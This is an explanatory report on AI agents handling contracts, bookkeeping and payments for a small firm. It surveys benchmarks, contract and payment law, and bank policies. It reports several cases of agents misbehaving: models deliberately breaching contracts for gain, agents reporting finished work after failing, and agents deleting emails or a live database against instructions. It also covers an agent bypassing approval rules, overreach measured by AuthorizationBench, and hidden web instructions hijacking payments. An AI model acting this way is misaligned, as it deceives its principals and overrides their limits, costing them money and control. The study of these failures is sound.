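GPT-5.6 Sol, as a customer, broke the contract most often, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. It complied in 83% of its turns before any breach by the supplier, about the same as an agent that skips one payment in six. It finished with an average of $366 in money and meals, compared with $344 for a program that tried to comply. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42% of games and also earned more than the compliant program. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke it in 16% and earned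 less.

These breaches were about as common in contracts that were easy to fulfil, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning, done partly by a language model, classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate.

The agents' standard instructions were only to maximise their own gain. When Sajja and Zimmermann forbade them to break the contract first, or told them the two sides would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to 2.8–13.1%, and profits fell too. With both additions, customers earned about as much as the compliant program, and suppliers earned considerably less.

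These rates do not predict how often agents would break real contracts, because a customer in the simulation that withholds the last payment never receives a reminder, a late fee or a court claim. The study also did not test human players, who might keep the money too. The experiment does show that these models, when told only to maximise their gain, did not treat a signed contract as a strict limit on what they could do. A firm that tells its agent to "get the best value" should also tell it to keep the firm's agreements, and can leave routine payments to ordinary scheduling software.

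An agent can also keep honoring a contract for too long when the other side does not. When the other side did nothing from the start, Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 as a supplier before it stopped buying ingredients, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. The model quickest to withhold its own payment was also well protected against a partner that never paid.

### When software can bind its principal

The practice may have made a contract if its agent emails "we accept", even if nobody there has read the terms. The main American rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York had adopted by 2021. It allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did or the terms they agreed, and it also allows a program to form a contract with a person. The Act defines an electronic agent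 broadly enough to cover any program that acts without human review, and its official commentary left room for courts to apply the definition to software that learns.

The practice is in New York, but the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party the contract would bind.

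Both statutes remove the objection that no human took part. Ordinary contract law still decides whether the two sides agreed, and on what terms, so "we accept" might bind the practice while "that sounds workable" might not.

In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. It has legal force only in countries that enact it.

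For a quarter of a century, American law has had an answer to the basic question of whether software can form a contract. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* therefore goes too far on that question when it says the legal frameworks don't exist. The article was responding to Project Deal, the staff market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. Its question about what happens if an agent exceeds its mandate is more justified, since one agent arguably did so by buying its user a snowboard he already owned.

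### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the owner told her agent not to go above $1,150 and it accepted $1,200. A human office manager who did this would bind the practice if it had given the cleaning company good reason to think the manager could agree terms. Lawyers call this apparent authority. But software isn't a legal person, so a court might instead treat the agent as a tool, like a fax machine. The email would then count as the owner's own message, and an instruction the company never saw would not help her. For a modest overreach like this one, she probably has a contract at $1,200 under either approach.

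They may differ when the terms are absurd. If the agent agreed to $12,000 a month, the company would have reason to suspect a mistake, and contract law sometimes releases a party whose mistake the other side knew about. Under the UNCITRAL text, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, this.

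Establishing what anyone knew is harder when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what its programmer knew when writing the code. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but a language model generates its replies as it goes, and neither its developer nor the practice's owner can list in advance what it might agree to.

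A court might therefore have to decide whether an owner should "reasonably expect" her agent's known failings, such as its readiness to accept the other side's edits. It might also have to decide whether a company can enforce terms it won by manipulating the agent, or what happens when a stranger's hidden instructions caused the agent to accept. Legal IT Insider asks whether the firm using the agent, the AI provider or whoever wrote the agent's instructions should then bear the loss.

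The owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by telling the cleaning company at the start that her agent may discuss terms but that only her signature makes a contract. The company would then find it hard to claim it believed the agent had the power to accept. The notice works best if software adds it to every message, because the agent might leave it out.

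## Bookkeeping, purchases and payments, and who bears the loss

Once the owner of the architecture practice has signed the cleaning contract, her agent has to record each monthly bill, pay it and check it against the bank statement. Agents still get much accounting work wrong, although it looks safer to delegate than negotiation because the price is fixed and the sums have a right answer. When a mistake leads to a wrong payment, who bears the loss depends on how the agent paid, and sometimes on terms the owner's bank changed last month.

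### Closing a month's books

At the end of each month, a bookkeeper "closes the books". The main steps are reconciliation, or comparing the firm's ledger with outside records such as bank statements, and accruals, or recording costs the firm has incurred but not yet been billed for.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this work in July. The AI-data company Mercor built the test with Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, and each task required the agent to find and read about seven or eight files. Every model attempted every task eight times. A language model marked the answers against an average of 13.7 criteria per task, and its marks matched the majority view of three human experts 97.1% of the time.

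Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51.5%. But no model got more than 2.6% of the 160 tasks, or about four, fully right on all eight attempts (pass^8). The best score for getting a task fully right at least once in eight attempts was only 21.5%, so the low pass^8 scores were not mainly due to bad luck on a few attempts.

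These scores understate how well the agents would do routine bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose tasks from companies where three earlier models had done badly. Unlike a junior accountant, the agents also could not ask questions. But the test was easier in other ways, since it left out tax, foreign currencies and groups of companies.

The models' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models and found that none came from misusing a tool. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a report by a charity's programme director as written permission from a donor, and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In a practice task about a law firm, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check costs that clients would later repay. It found that two records both showed a balance of zero and reported that the records agreed. The balance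 was zero because the firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as its own expense, and the model missed those fees.

A harness (the software around the model) that Ramp helped to design raised scores by an average of only 1.2 percentage points. Spending more raised some models' scores a lot, but not in proportion to the cost. With a budget of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 used $32.36 on average and Muse Spark 1.1 used $5.25, but their scores were within four points of each other.

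### Spreadsheets, bank policies and finance workflows

Newer models have the same trouble with judgement when they build financial spreadsheets. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents in the autumn, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 101 tasks such as forecasting a company's cash or scheduling its debt. Each agent had to build the workbook from only instructions and input data. The top agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 16% of the tasks.

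That figure is low partly because a pass required a well-made workbook as well as correct numbers. An agent could fail for using fixed dates that would prevent anyone from reusing the model next year. On the numbers alone, the best agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and on 45% of the hard ones. These figures would matter more to the practice owner if she only wanted to know whether the firm can afford a new hire in March. Poeltl and colleagues report no score for human modellers, who also make spreadsheet errors.

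Misread instructions caused 44% of the wrong results. Some agents, told to pay salaries every two weeks, paid a full month's salary each time. A lack of professional judgement caused another 28%. The agents' built-in checks often didn't help, because they compared the workbook's figures only with each other. In dozens of workbooks, a summary cell could show "OK" even though some of the checks it summarized had broken.

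Real company files are harder to work with than clean inputs. *Finch* (2026) collected 172 finance and accounting jobs involving 1,710 spreadsheets. Human graders passed 38.4% of the work by GPT-5.1 Pro, now an old model.

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach in τ-bench's airline tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to customer service at a simulated financial company, where the agent must also find the right rule by searching about 700 linked policy documents before it changes an account. *Learning on the Job* (2026) puts the best published success rate at around 25% on a single attempt. Even with the necessary documents placed directly in the prompt, the best models reached only about 40%, so applying the rules was also hard.

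*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, April 2026) tests agents on work that crosses several applications. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, a company that connects business software. The test includes at least 100 private tasks each in finance, sales, marketing, operations, support and human resources. An agent must find the right commands among roughly 500, follow company policy and leave the correct data in every application, and it gets no credit for partial work. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 9.9% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.6% and GPT-5.4 7.6%. The paper reports only these combined scores, so it does not show whether finance is harder than the other areas.

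The tasks were also deliberately difficult, with irrelevant records, misleadingly similar names and policies that overrode one another. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small Claude Haiku model scored 97%. Most bookkeeping probably falls between these extremes. Entering one clear invoice resembles the simple set, while deciding whether a disputed invoice needs paying may involve checking an email, a contract and a spreadsheet of exceptions.

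The most important finding for a small firm is that agents often reported success after failing. This happened in 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Typically, an agent handled some of the items on a list and then reported the whole job as finished. The owner can easily catch this by comparing the number of invoices received with the number in the ledger.

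### How one wrong entry spreads

An error in the books lasts longer than an error in an email, because each month starts from the previous month's balances. Suppose the agent records the first $1,150 cleaning bill as office furniture. Furniture is an asset, so the firm deducts its cost from profit over several years. If that period is five years, the firm deducts $1,150 / 60, or $19.17, in the first month instead of the full $1,150.

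The table shows how much the firm's books then overstate its total profit since the contract began. In one column the agent makes the mistake once, and in the other it repeats it each month by copying the previous month's entry, as a consistent agent may well do.

| End of month | One wrong entry | Same wrong entry every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,131 | $1,131 |
| 3 | $1,093 | $3,335 |
| 6 | $1,035 | $6,498 |
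| 12 | $920 | $12,305 |

The bank reconciliation succeeds every month because the right amount left the account, and the ledger balances because every entry has two equal sides. The owner might not discover the problem until her accountant asks why a twelve-person office bought furniture twelve times. By then she may have paid herself out of profit that did not exist. She should therefore check the first entry for every new supplier, since later ones are likely to follow it.

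Errors spread through financial forecasts in the same way. In one task from Poeltl and colleagues, an agent had to model a company's finances for each of 3,653 days. If it forgot to deduct a $100 expense from cash on an early day, the cash balance would be wrong on every later day. GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's Excel add-in, built the daily balance sheet incorrectly, and its cash figure was off by about 47 million.

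Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, the best-known test over many months. The research company Penrose compared models with a human accountant, using a year of financial data from a real software business. The article counts the experiment as a failure for AI, but the models date from 2025 or earlier. Benchek and colleagues' newer test uses a snapshot of each company at a single month-end, so it cannot show how far today's models would drift over a year.

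### A $480 bill paid as $4,800

A firm can correct a misposted bill in its ledger, but a payment puts its money in someone else's account. If an agent reads a carpet cleaner's bill for $480.00 as $4,800 and pays it, American law generally requires the cleaner to return the extra $4,320 because it was paid by mistake. An honest cleaner will send it back. The payment rules matter if the cleaner refuses, disappears or goes bankrupt.

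If the owner pays a household bill with her personal credit card, the federal rule Regulation Z limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The owner gave her agent the card to pay this bill, so the limit probably does not apply.

She may still be able to dispute the charge as a billing error. Her notice must reach the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and she can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Billing errors include goods or services not delivered as agreed and refunds that never reached the account. A wrong amount entered by her own agent does not clearly fit any category. She can also sometimes refuse to pay the issuer because of a dispute with the merchant, but generally only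 if the purchase was above $50 and made in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, and only up to the amount she still owes on it.

The practice's business card has less protection. The $50 limit on unauthorised use still applies, although an employer with ten or more cards from the same issuer can agree to different terms. The rules on billing errors and merchant disputes generally do not cover business cards, so in those cases the practice would have to rely on the merchant, the card contract and the card network's dispute rules.

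Regulation E covers transfers from the owner's personal bank account. If a thief uses her stolen login, she loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if she is slower. She can lose more if transfers continue more than 60 days after a statement showed the first theft. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if she gave the login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The official commentary adds that the customer is fully liable when such a person exceeds the authority she gave. If the same rule covers AI agents, the owner bears the $4,320. She could claim that the transfer was "incorrect", but the bank would answer that it sent exactly the amount it was told to send.

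Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. A wire from the practice's account comes under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. A payment order binds the customer if the customer authorised it or is responsible for it under agency law. Even an unauthorised order usually binds the customer if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The customer can then avoid the loss only by proving that whoever caused the order had no role in the customer's payments and did not use the customer's systems or information to gain access.

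Article 4A has a rule for wrong amounts that fits the $4,800 payment to the cleaner well. A bank and its customer can agree on a procedure for detecting errors, such as a phone call before any payment above $1,000. If the customer followed the procedure and the bank did not, and the check would have caught the mistake, the customer does not have to pay the excess. Without such an agreement, the practice can ask its bank to cancel the payment. Once the cleaner's bank has accepted the wire, cancellation is possible only in a few cases. Overpayment is one of them, but the cleaner's bank would still have to agree.

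The next table shows who is likely to bear the loss if the payee does not return the money. It also covers two cases of fraud, because the law treats fraud differently from an honest mistake.

| | Consumer credit card | Consumer bank transfer | Business wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the bill | Probably the customer | Probably the customer | The customer, unless the bank skipped an agreed error check |
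| A thief steals the login or card number from the customer | The issuer, above $50 | The bank, above $50 or $500, if the customer reports it in time | Usually the customer, if the bank followed the security procedure |
| A stranger's hidden instructions make the agent pay | Disputed | Disputed | Probably the customer, if the bank followed the security procedure |

### Whether the agent is a "person"

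Regulation E refers to transfers by a "person", which it defines as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. As with contracts, a court might treat the agent as the customer's tool, so that she made the transfer herself, or it might treat the company that runs the agent as the person she gave her login to. Either way, she would probably pay for a mistake that didn't involve fraud.

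The two readings lead to different results if a stranger takes control of the agent. Regulation E's commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the customer's login through fraud or robbery. But if a stranger hides text on a web page that causes the agent to send $4,800, the stranger never obtains the login. The bank could argue that the customer gave the agent access and must accept what it did, while the customer could argue that the stranger started the transfer without her authority.

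The company that provides the agent might also have to investigate errors. Regulation E places this and other duties on a firm that issues a means of access to an account and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers, even if the firm holds no money itself. Some agent providers might fit that description. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), regulators have privately indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

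Customers have a better chance of a refund than some coverage suggests. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* calls a refund highly unlikely because a customer who hands over her login has acted voluntarily. That is probably right when an agent misreads a bill, but too broad when someone hijacks the agent or steals the password. Customers also cannot waive their rights under the federal statute behind Regulation E, and the regulation's commentary forbids banks to increase a customer's liability because she was careless or signed an agreement.

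### Customer authentication in the UK and EU

European law puts more weight on how a customer approves a payment. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which the UK wrote into its own regulations in 2017, requires "strong customer authentication" for most online payments. The customer must prove her identity with two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the approval must also be tied to a particular amount and payee.

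If the carpet cleaner were in Dublin and the agent prepared a transfer of €4,800, the owner's banking app would show her that amount and the cleaner's name before she approved it, so she would have a good chance of noticing the extra zero. If the agent changed the amount afterwards, her approval would no longer be valid. The rule requires a human check on each payment, whatever settings the agent's maker has chosen, but the check helps only if the customer reads the screen.

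The same rule makes it difficult for an agent to pay while its principal is unavailable. Banks may skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, or £25 in the UK, with limits on how many can be made in a row. They may also skip it for a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, which would cover the monthly cleaning fee but not a sudden €4,800. A customer can also put a payee on a list of trusted recipients, and that exemption has no ceiling on the amount, so an agent could overpay a trusted cleaner tenfold without any new approval.

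A merchant can also collect money under a mandate that the customer authenticated earlier. If the mandate did not state an exact amount and the merchant takes more than the customer could reasonably have expected, she can generally claim a refund from her bank within eight weeks. This is the European rule that comes closest to covering the $4,800 error, but it applies only to payments collected by or through the payee.

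The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50, or £35 in the UK, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that her phone and fingerprint were used does not by itself prove that she authorised the payment. Lawyers can therefore still dispute whether a broad instruction, such as "pay whatever the cleaner bills", amounts to consent to a particular wrong sum. The UK's scheme for reimbursing victims of payment scams would not cover that payment, because the scheme requires deception and the cleaner deceived nobody.

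European law also regulates companies that start payments from customers' bank accounts. Such a company needs a licence, must identify itself to the bank, and may not change the amount or payee that the customer approved. In return, banks must give it access unless they have objective reasons to refuse. An AI company whose agent types the customer's password into the bank's website would have trouble meeting these conditions. The practice would get weaker protection than its owner. The UK treats a business with fewer than ten staff much like a consumer, but a bank can contract out of many of these rules with a firm that has twelve staff.

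### Agents inside customers' accounts

American banks have no comparable duty to admit outside payment companies, and in October 2026 they began to block agents. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, told investors on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents such as Meta's Muse act inside customers' accounts. Within a week, Citigroup confirmed a similar ban and the broker Charles Schwab told reporters that it was blocking agents. According to National Law Review, all three still allow, or are developing, connections that let an agent read information but not move money.

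Later in the month, the news site Axios reported that banks had found agents already operating in customers' accounts. According to Engadget, some had done things nobody appeared to have asked for, such as contacting a bank's call centre. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that most seemed to be using valid logins customers had given them, while others appeared to have got in without permission.

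This evidence is thin because it comes from unnamed people at banks that were then defending their restrictions, and the articles give neither the number of accounts nor the total losses. These sources also cannot know what a customer told her agent to do. Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week, the firm blocks unauthorised agents trying to move clients' money. That is a tiny number for a large broker, though it includes only the attempts that Schwab recognised.

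Other banks have changed who pays when something goes wrong. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that from 24 November, the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as the customer's own. The bank also reserves the right to block such tools. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish account of the full terms, adds that customers are responsible even when an agent does more than they authorized. A customer who withdraws an agent's permission must keep proof and show it to the bank on request.

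Much of this extends an old rule from people to software. The previous (May) version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for everything a human delegate did, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", "unless prohibited by applicable law". Regulation E's commentary also generally holds customers responsible when people they authorized exceed their authority, so the new terms probably change little when an agent misreads a bill.

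The demand for proof goes further than Regulation E, which only requires a consumer to notify the bank. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot see it. A consultant quoted by Realtid asked what would happen if a customer could prove that the agent carried on after she told it to stop. Under Regulation E, her safest course is to tell the bank as well and change her password.

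Citigroup's terms go further still, holding customers responsible even if the AI tool leaks their login or someone hacks the tool, according to Realtid. This is the part of the terms most likely to conflict with federal law on consumer accounts. The terms do not apply to the bank's own AI tools. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citi said it wanted to make the risks of sharing a login clearer. JPMorgan Chase's terms also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. National Law Review gives their start date as 1 January 2027, while More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, gives 27 October 2026.

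Shops are moving in the same direction. Target now treats a purchase by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

### American Express's promise to cover mistakes

American Express has taken the opposite approach, promising in April that "in the future" it would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. The protection applies only if the agent is registered with the company and sends it a record of what the customer asked for.

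The company published its design for that record, called Intent Intelligence, on 13 October. The customer approves the instructions and their limits, such as the merchant and a maximum budget. The system then creates an identification number and a digital token for that approval. The agent exchanges the token for a payment credential that stands in for the real card number, and the card issuer can compare the purchase with the record before the money moves. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that nobody has yet put the system into use.

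If this record showed that the owner had approved up to $500 for the carpet cleaner, a payment of $4,800 would plainly be the agent's error, and the issuer could probably stop it. American Express says it will also protect merchants from having to return the money in such cases (Musat, 2026, *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*). American Express, or perhaps the agent's provider, would then bear the loss. If a criminal had taken control of the agent, American Express would treat the payment as fraud.

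The cover is much weaker for vague requests. American Express warns that it may reject claims where the customer asked for something subjective, such as the "best" product. Customers must also try to return the goods before making a claim. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that a startup founder told his agent to get him a speaking slot at the Davos economic forum. The agent got one for a $30,000 fee that he could not afford. If he had set no budget, a record of his request would have shown that the agent did what he asked.

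People already seem to distinguish between small and large purchases. In an American Express survey of US consumers, 52% were comfortable letting an agent buy cheap everyday items, but only 15% were comfortable with expensive ones such as appliances. In August, a survey by the payments company NMI found that 58% of respondents worried about an agent buying the wrong item and 60% about overspending, according to ABC Money. PYMNTS reports that half of Americans have bought something with AI's help, but only 24% would let an agent both shop and pay. All three companies do business in or around payments, and respondents did not have to act on their answers, so the figures are better evidence of what makes people cautious than of how many will use agents.

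### What six banks proposed

In September, before the wave of restrictions, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published a paper on how agents should shop and pay. Its principles cover transparency, safety, privacy, choice, and the ability of different systems to work together. They are voluntary and have no timetable, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026).

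The banks propose that liability for a loss should fall on the party responsible for the stage where the risk or error entered the process, and that every company involved should help resolve disputes. For the $4,800 payment, the agent's provider would bear the loss if the agent misread a clear bill, the cleaner would bear it if the bill was wrong, and the owner would bear it if she typed the wrong amount into her request. This rule seems fairer than making the customer bear every loss, but someone would have to establish where the error arose. The banks therefore want records of the customer's instructions, identity and intention that others can inspect.

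The paper also warns that an agent might favour one product or payment method over a better one for the customer because its provider earns more commission from it or spends less on computing by recommending it. *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports the banks' related concern that agents may steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. An agent would do this if it paid the cleaner by bank transfer to save a card fee.

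The principles' section on choice warns against restricting agents' access to platforms, yet Bank of America, which had signed the paper, cautioned customers on 27 October against giving their logins to agents. The two positions are consistent if the bank intends to offer agents a safer way to access accounts. The group plans a second paper on how to put the principles into practice, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

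### Blocking agents or supporting them

Banks have a strong security argument against agents that use a customer's password. The bank cannot tell such an agent from the customer, so the agent can do everything the customer can, with no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. Sharing logins also defeats the purpose of a second security check and gets customers used to giving their codes to anything presented as an agent. National Law Review notes that criminals are already running phishing campaigns with fake agents.

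Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%, and an agent could move idle money automatically. On a balance of $20,000, the customer would gain at least $640 a year. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. This motive is a reason to doubt a bank that says it blocks outside agents for safety while it builds its own and offers no alternative, though the security argument may still be right.

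Banks have reason to support agents because customers already use them. Banning customers from sharing passwords with agents will not stop those who are determined to do so, and it creates an incentive to make agents look as human as possible, which makes fraud harder to spot. The investor David Sacks, quoted by The Blaze, argues that banks should support customer-directed agents. He points to the connection between American Express and Muse, through which a user can grant, limit and withdraw access. Banks already know how to manage such access for people. Wells Fargo, for example, lets a business allow one delegate only to view an account and another to make transactions, each with a separate username.

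A bank can therefore block password logins and still support the agents its customers choose, which would address most of the security concerns. If it only blocks the logins, it protects customers from one danger but leaves them without the service they wanted. American regulation does not yet push banks toward either approach. A 2024 federal rule would have required them to share account data with companies that customers choose, but a court has suspended its enforcement and the consumer regulator is rewriting it.

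Until banks offer such connections, the practice can give its agent a read-only link for bookkeeping and have it prepare payments for the owner to approve in the bank's own app. She should also ask the bank which error checks it will agree to for wires. Under Article 4A, the bank would bear the $4,320 loss in only a few cases, and one of them is if it skipped a check it had agreed to.

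## Agents that exceed the authority they were given

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her mailbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and shut it down. The agent exceeded its authority, which is a different kind of failure from doing an assigned task badly, such as misreading a cleaning bill.

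### How an instruction can disappear

Yue blames compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job is about to fill the window, the harness replaces older text with a shorter summary. Yue's order to wait was in the older text. If the summary left it out, the model would have continued with a half-finished clean-up and a list of messages to delete, but no mention of approval.

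This is Yue's own diagnosis. Before the deletion, she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings files, but she said afterwards that she might have missed something.

She had trusted the agent because it had handled a small "toy" inbox well for weeks. But that inbox was apparently never large enough to overflow the context window and trigger compaction, so the trial never tested the step she thinks failed. Many successful runs on a small mailbox are decent evidence that the agent can handle another small one, but almost none that it can handle one large enough to need compaction. A trial therefore has to vary the conditions as well as count successes.

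After the deletion, the agent produced an apology and saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show its plan and get approval first. A saved rule may last longer than a sentence in a long conversation because the harness can reload it, but the model still has to follow it. If the agent's login had not allowed deletion, Yue's data would have been safe even after the agent lost the instruction.

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that speakers on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona soon debated who was to blame in the case. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, argued there that technology companies have too often escaped responsibility by blaming the algorithm. She wants audits that trace an agent's actions from end to end.

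Other agents have done more damage by breaking rules. Wang and colleagues report that a coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. That same year, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's wide access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. These cases, like other incident reports, show that agents exceed their authority but not how often they do so.

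### Writing down where the authority ends

To measure overreach, researchers first have to specify what an agent may not do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for AuthorizationBench, a benchmark released in October, with an "authorisation contract" for each of 44 real cases of overreach. The cases come from news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. Each contract is a marking guide with three parts, and the agent sees only the first.

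For the architecture practice, the first part might be the instruction "Find out what the cleaning company would charge for another year." The second part lists what counts as completing the job, such as reporting a price the company has quoted. The third part lists actions outside the agent's authority, such as accepting the quote or telling the company the practice's budget. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes any action listed in the third part, even if it also gets the price and no one suffers a loss.

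Each task also puts some pressure on the agent to exceed its authority, because agents rarely do so without a reason. Zhang and colleagues identified 14 kinds of pressure, five from the principal's own instructions or settings and nine from elsewhere in the agent's surroundings. The table applies six of them to the practice.

| Pressure | How it might arise at the practice |
|---|---|
| Vague authority | "Sort out the cleaning contract" does not say whether the agent may accept an offer |
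| An old instruction that no longer applies | Last year the owner wanted every cleaning bill paid at once, but she is now disputing one |
| A tempting item nearby | An overdue electricity bill sits beside the cleaning bill that the agent should pay |
| An inconvenient permitted route | The proper way to change a supplier's details takes six steps, and a shortcut takes one |
| Persuasion by someone without authority | The cleaning manager writes that other clients simply confirm by email |
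| Too much material | An early instruction to wait gets lost among thousands of messages |

The team expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure. The tasks include 38 in office work, 34 in shopping and 28 in finance. The simulated software did not block the forbidden actions, but every task could be completed with permitted ones. The agent could also consult its principal, played by another language model, which replied only when asked and refused anything outside the agent's authority.

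Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran each model in three harnesses and at low and high reasoning effort, which sets how much the model works through a problem before acting. They made one attempt per task in each setup, for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the results, and a human who checked 100 runs agreed with it about overreach in 97.

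### Overreach in finished work

The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. Across combinations of model, effort level and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. For some models, the rate also depended on the harness. Averaged over both effort levels, GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

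Agents exceeded their authority about as often when they completed the task as when they failed. Overreach occurred in 19.1% of the 6,327 completed runs. In one example, the principal asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts some of the principal's private code there, then reports the correct fix, which would satisfy someone who read only the final report.

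More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The rate rose for some combinations of model and harness and fell for others, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Higher stakes didn't make the agents much more careful either. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would directly cause harm, such as a loss of money or a breach of privacy. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would cause harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only model that clearly took it less often when harm was likely. A principal therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will be more careful with a payment than with a calendar entry.

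Hostile content that an agent encounters can also steer it into actions that its principal never authorised. But when the team compared 87 pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under malicious pressure (17.6%), and the pattern held for all four models. Keeping attackers out would therefore not prevent all overreach. The malicious material was written in advance, so the comparison doesn't show how agents would respond to an attacker who adapts to them. Overreach caused by an attacker may also do more harm, because the attacker can choose the most damaging action.

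### Asking the principal

Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the principal a question before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. The share of runs in which agents asked a question ranged from 8.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

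Asking may still not be the reason agents stayed within bounds. Some tasks may both prompt a question and make the boundary easier to see, and the adjustment did not remove such differences between tasks. The simulated principal also always refused forbidden actions that agents proposed, but a busy owner might approve one by mistake, which is a known weakness of approval prompts. Even if asking accounted for the whole difference, an agent that always asked would still have overreached in about one run in seven.

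### Why 19.2% is not an everyday rate

Every task in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark came from a case in which an agent had already overreached, or from a variation on one, and the team added pressure on purpose. Most office requests are probably less tempting, so the paper's claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised is too strong. Nobody has measured how often real requests contain a comparable temptation, but if one in 20 of the practice's requests did, and its agent never overreached on the other 19, the overall rate would be about 1% (0.05 × the benchmark's 19.2%).

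Two features of the test could make agents look better than they are. The judge counted only the actions listed in each contract, so an agent could overreach in an unlisted way and still pass. The runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they don't test agents that work for days.

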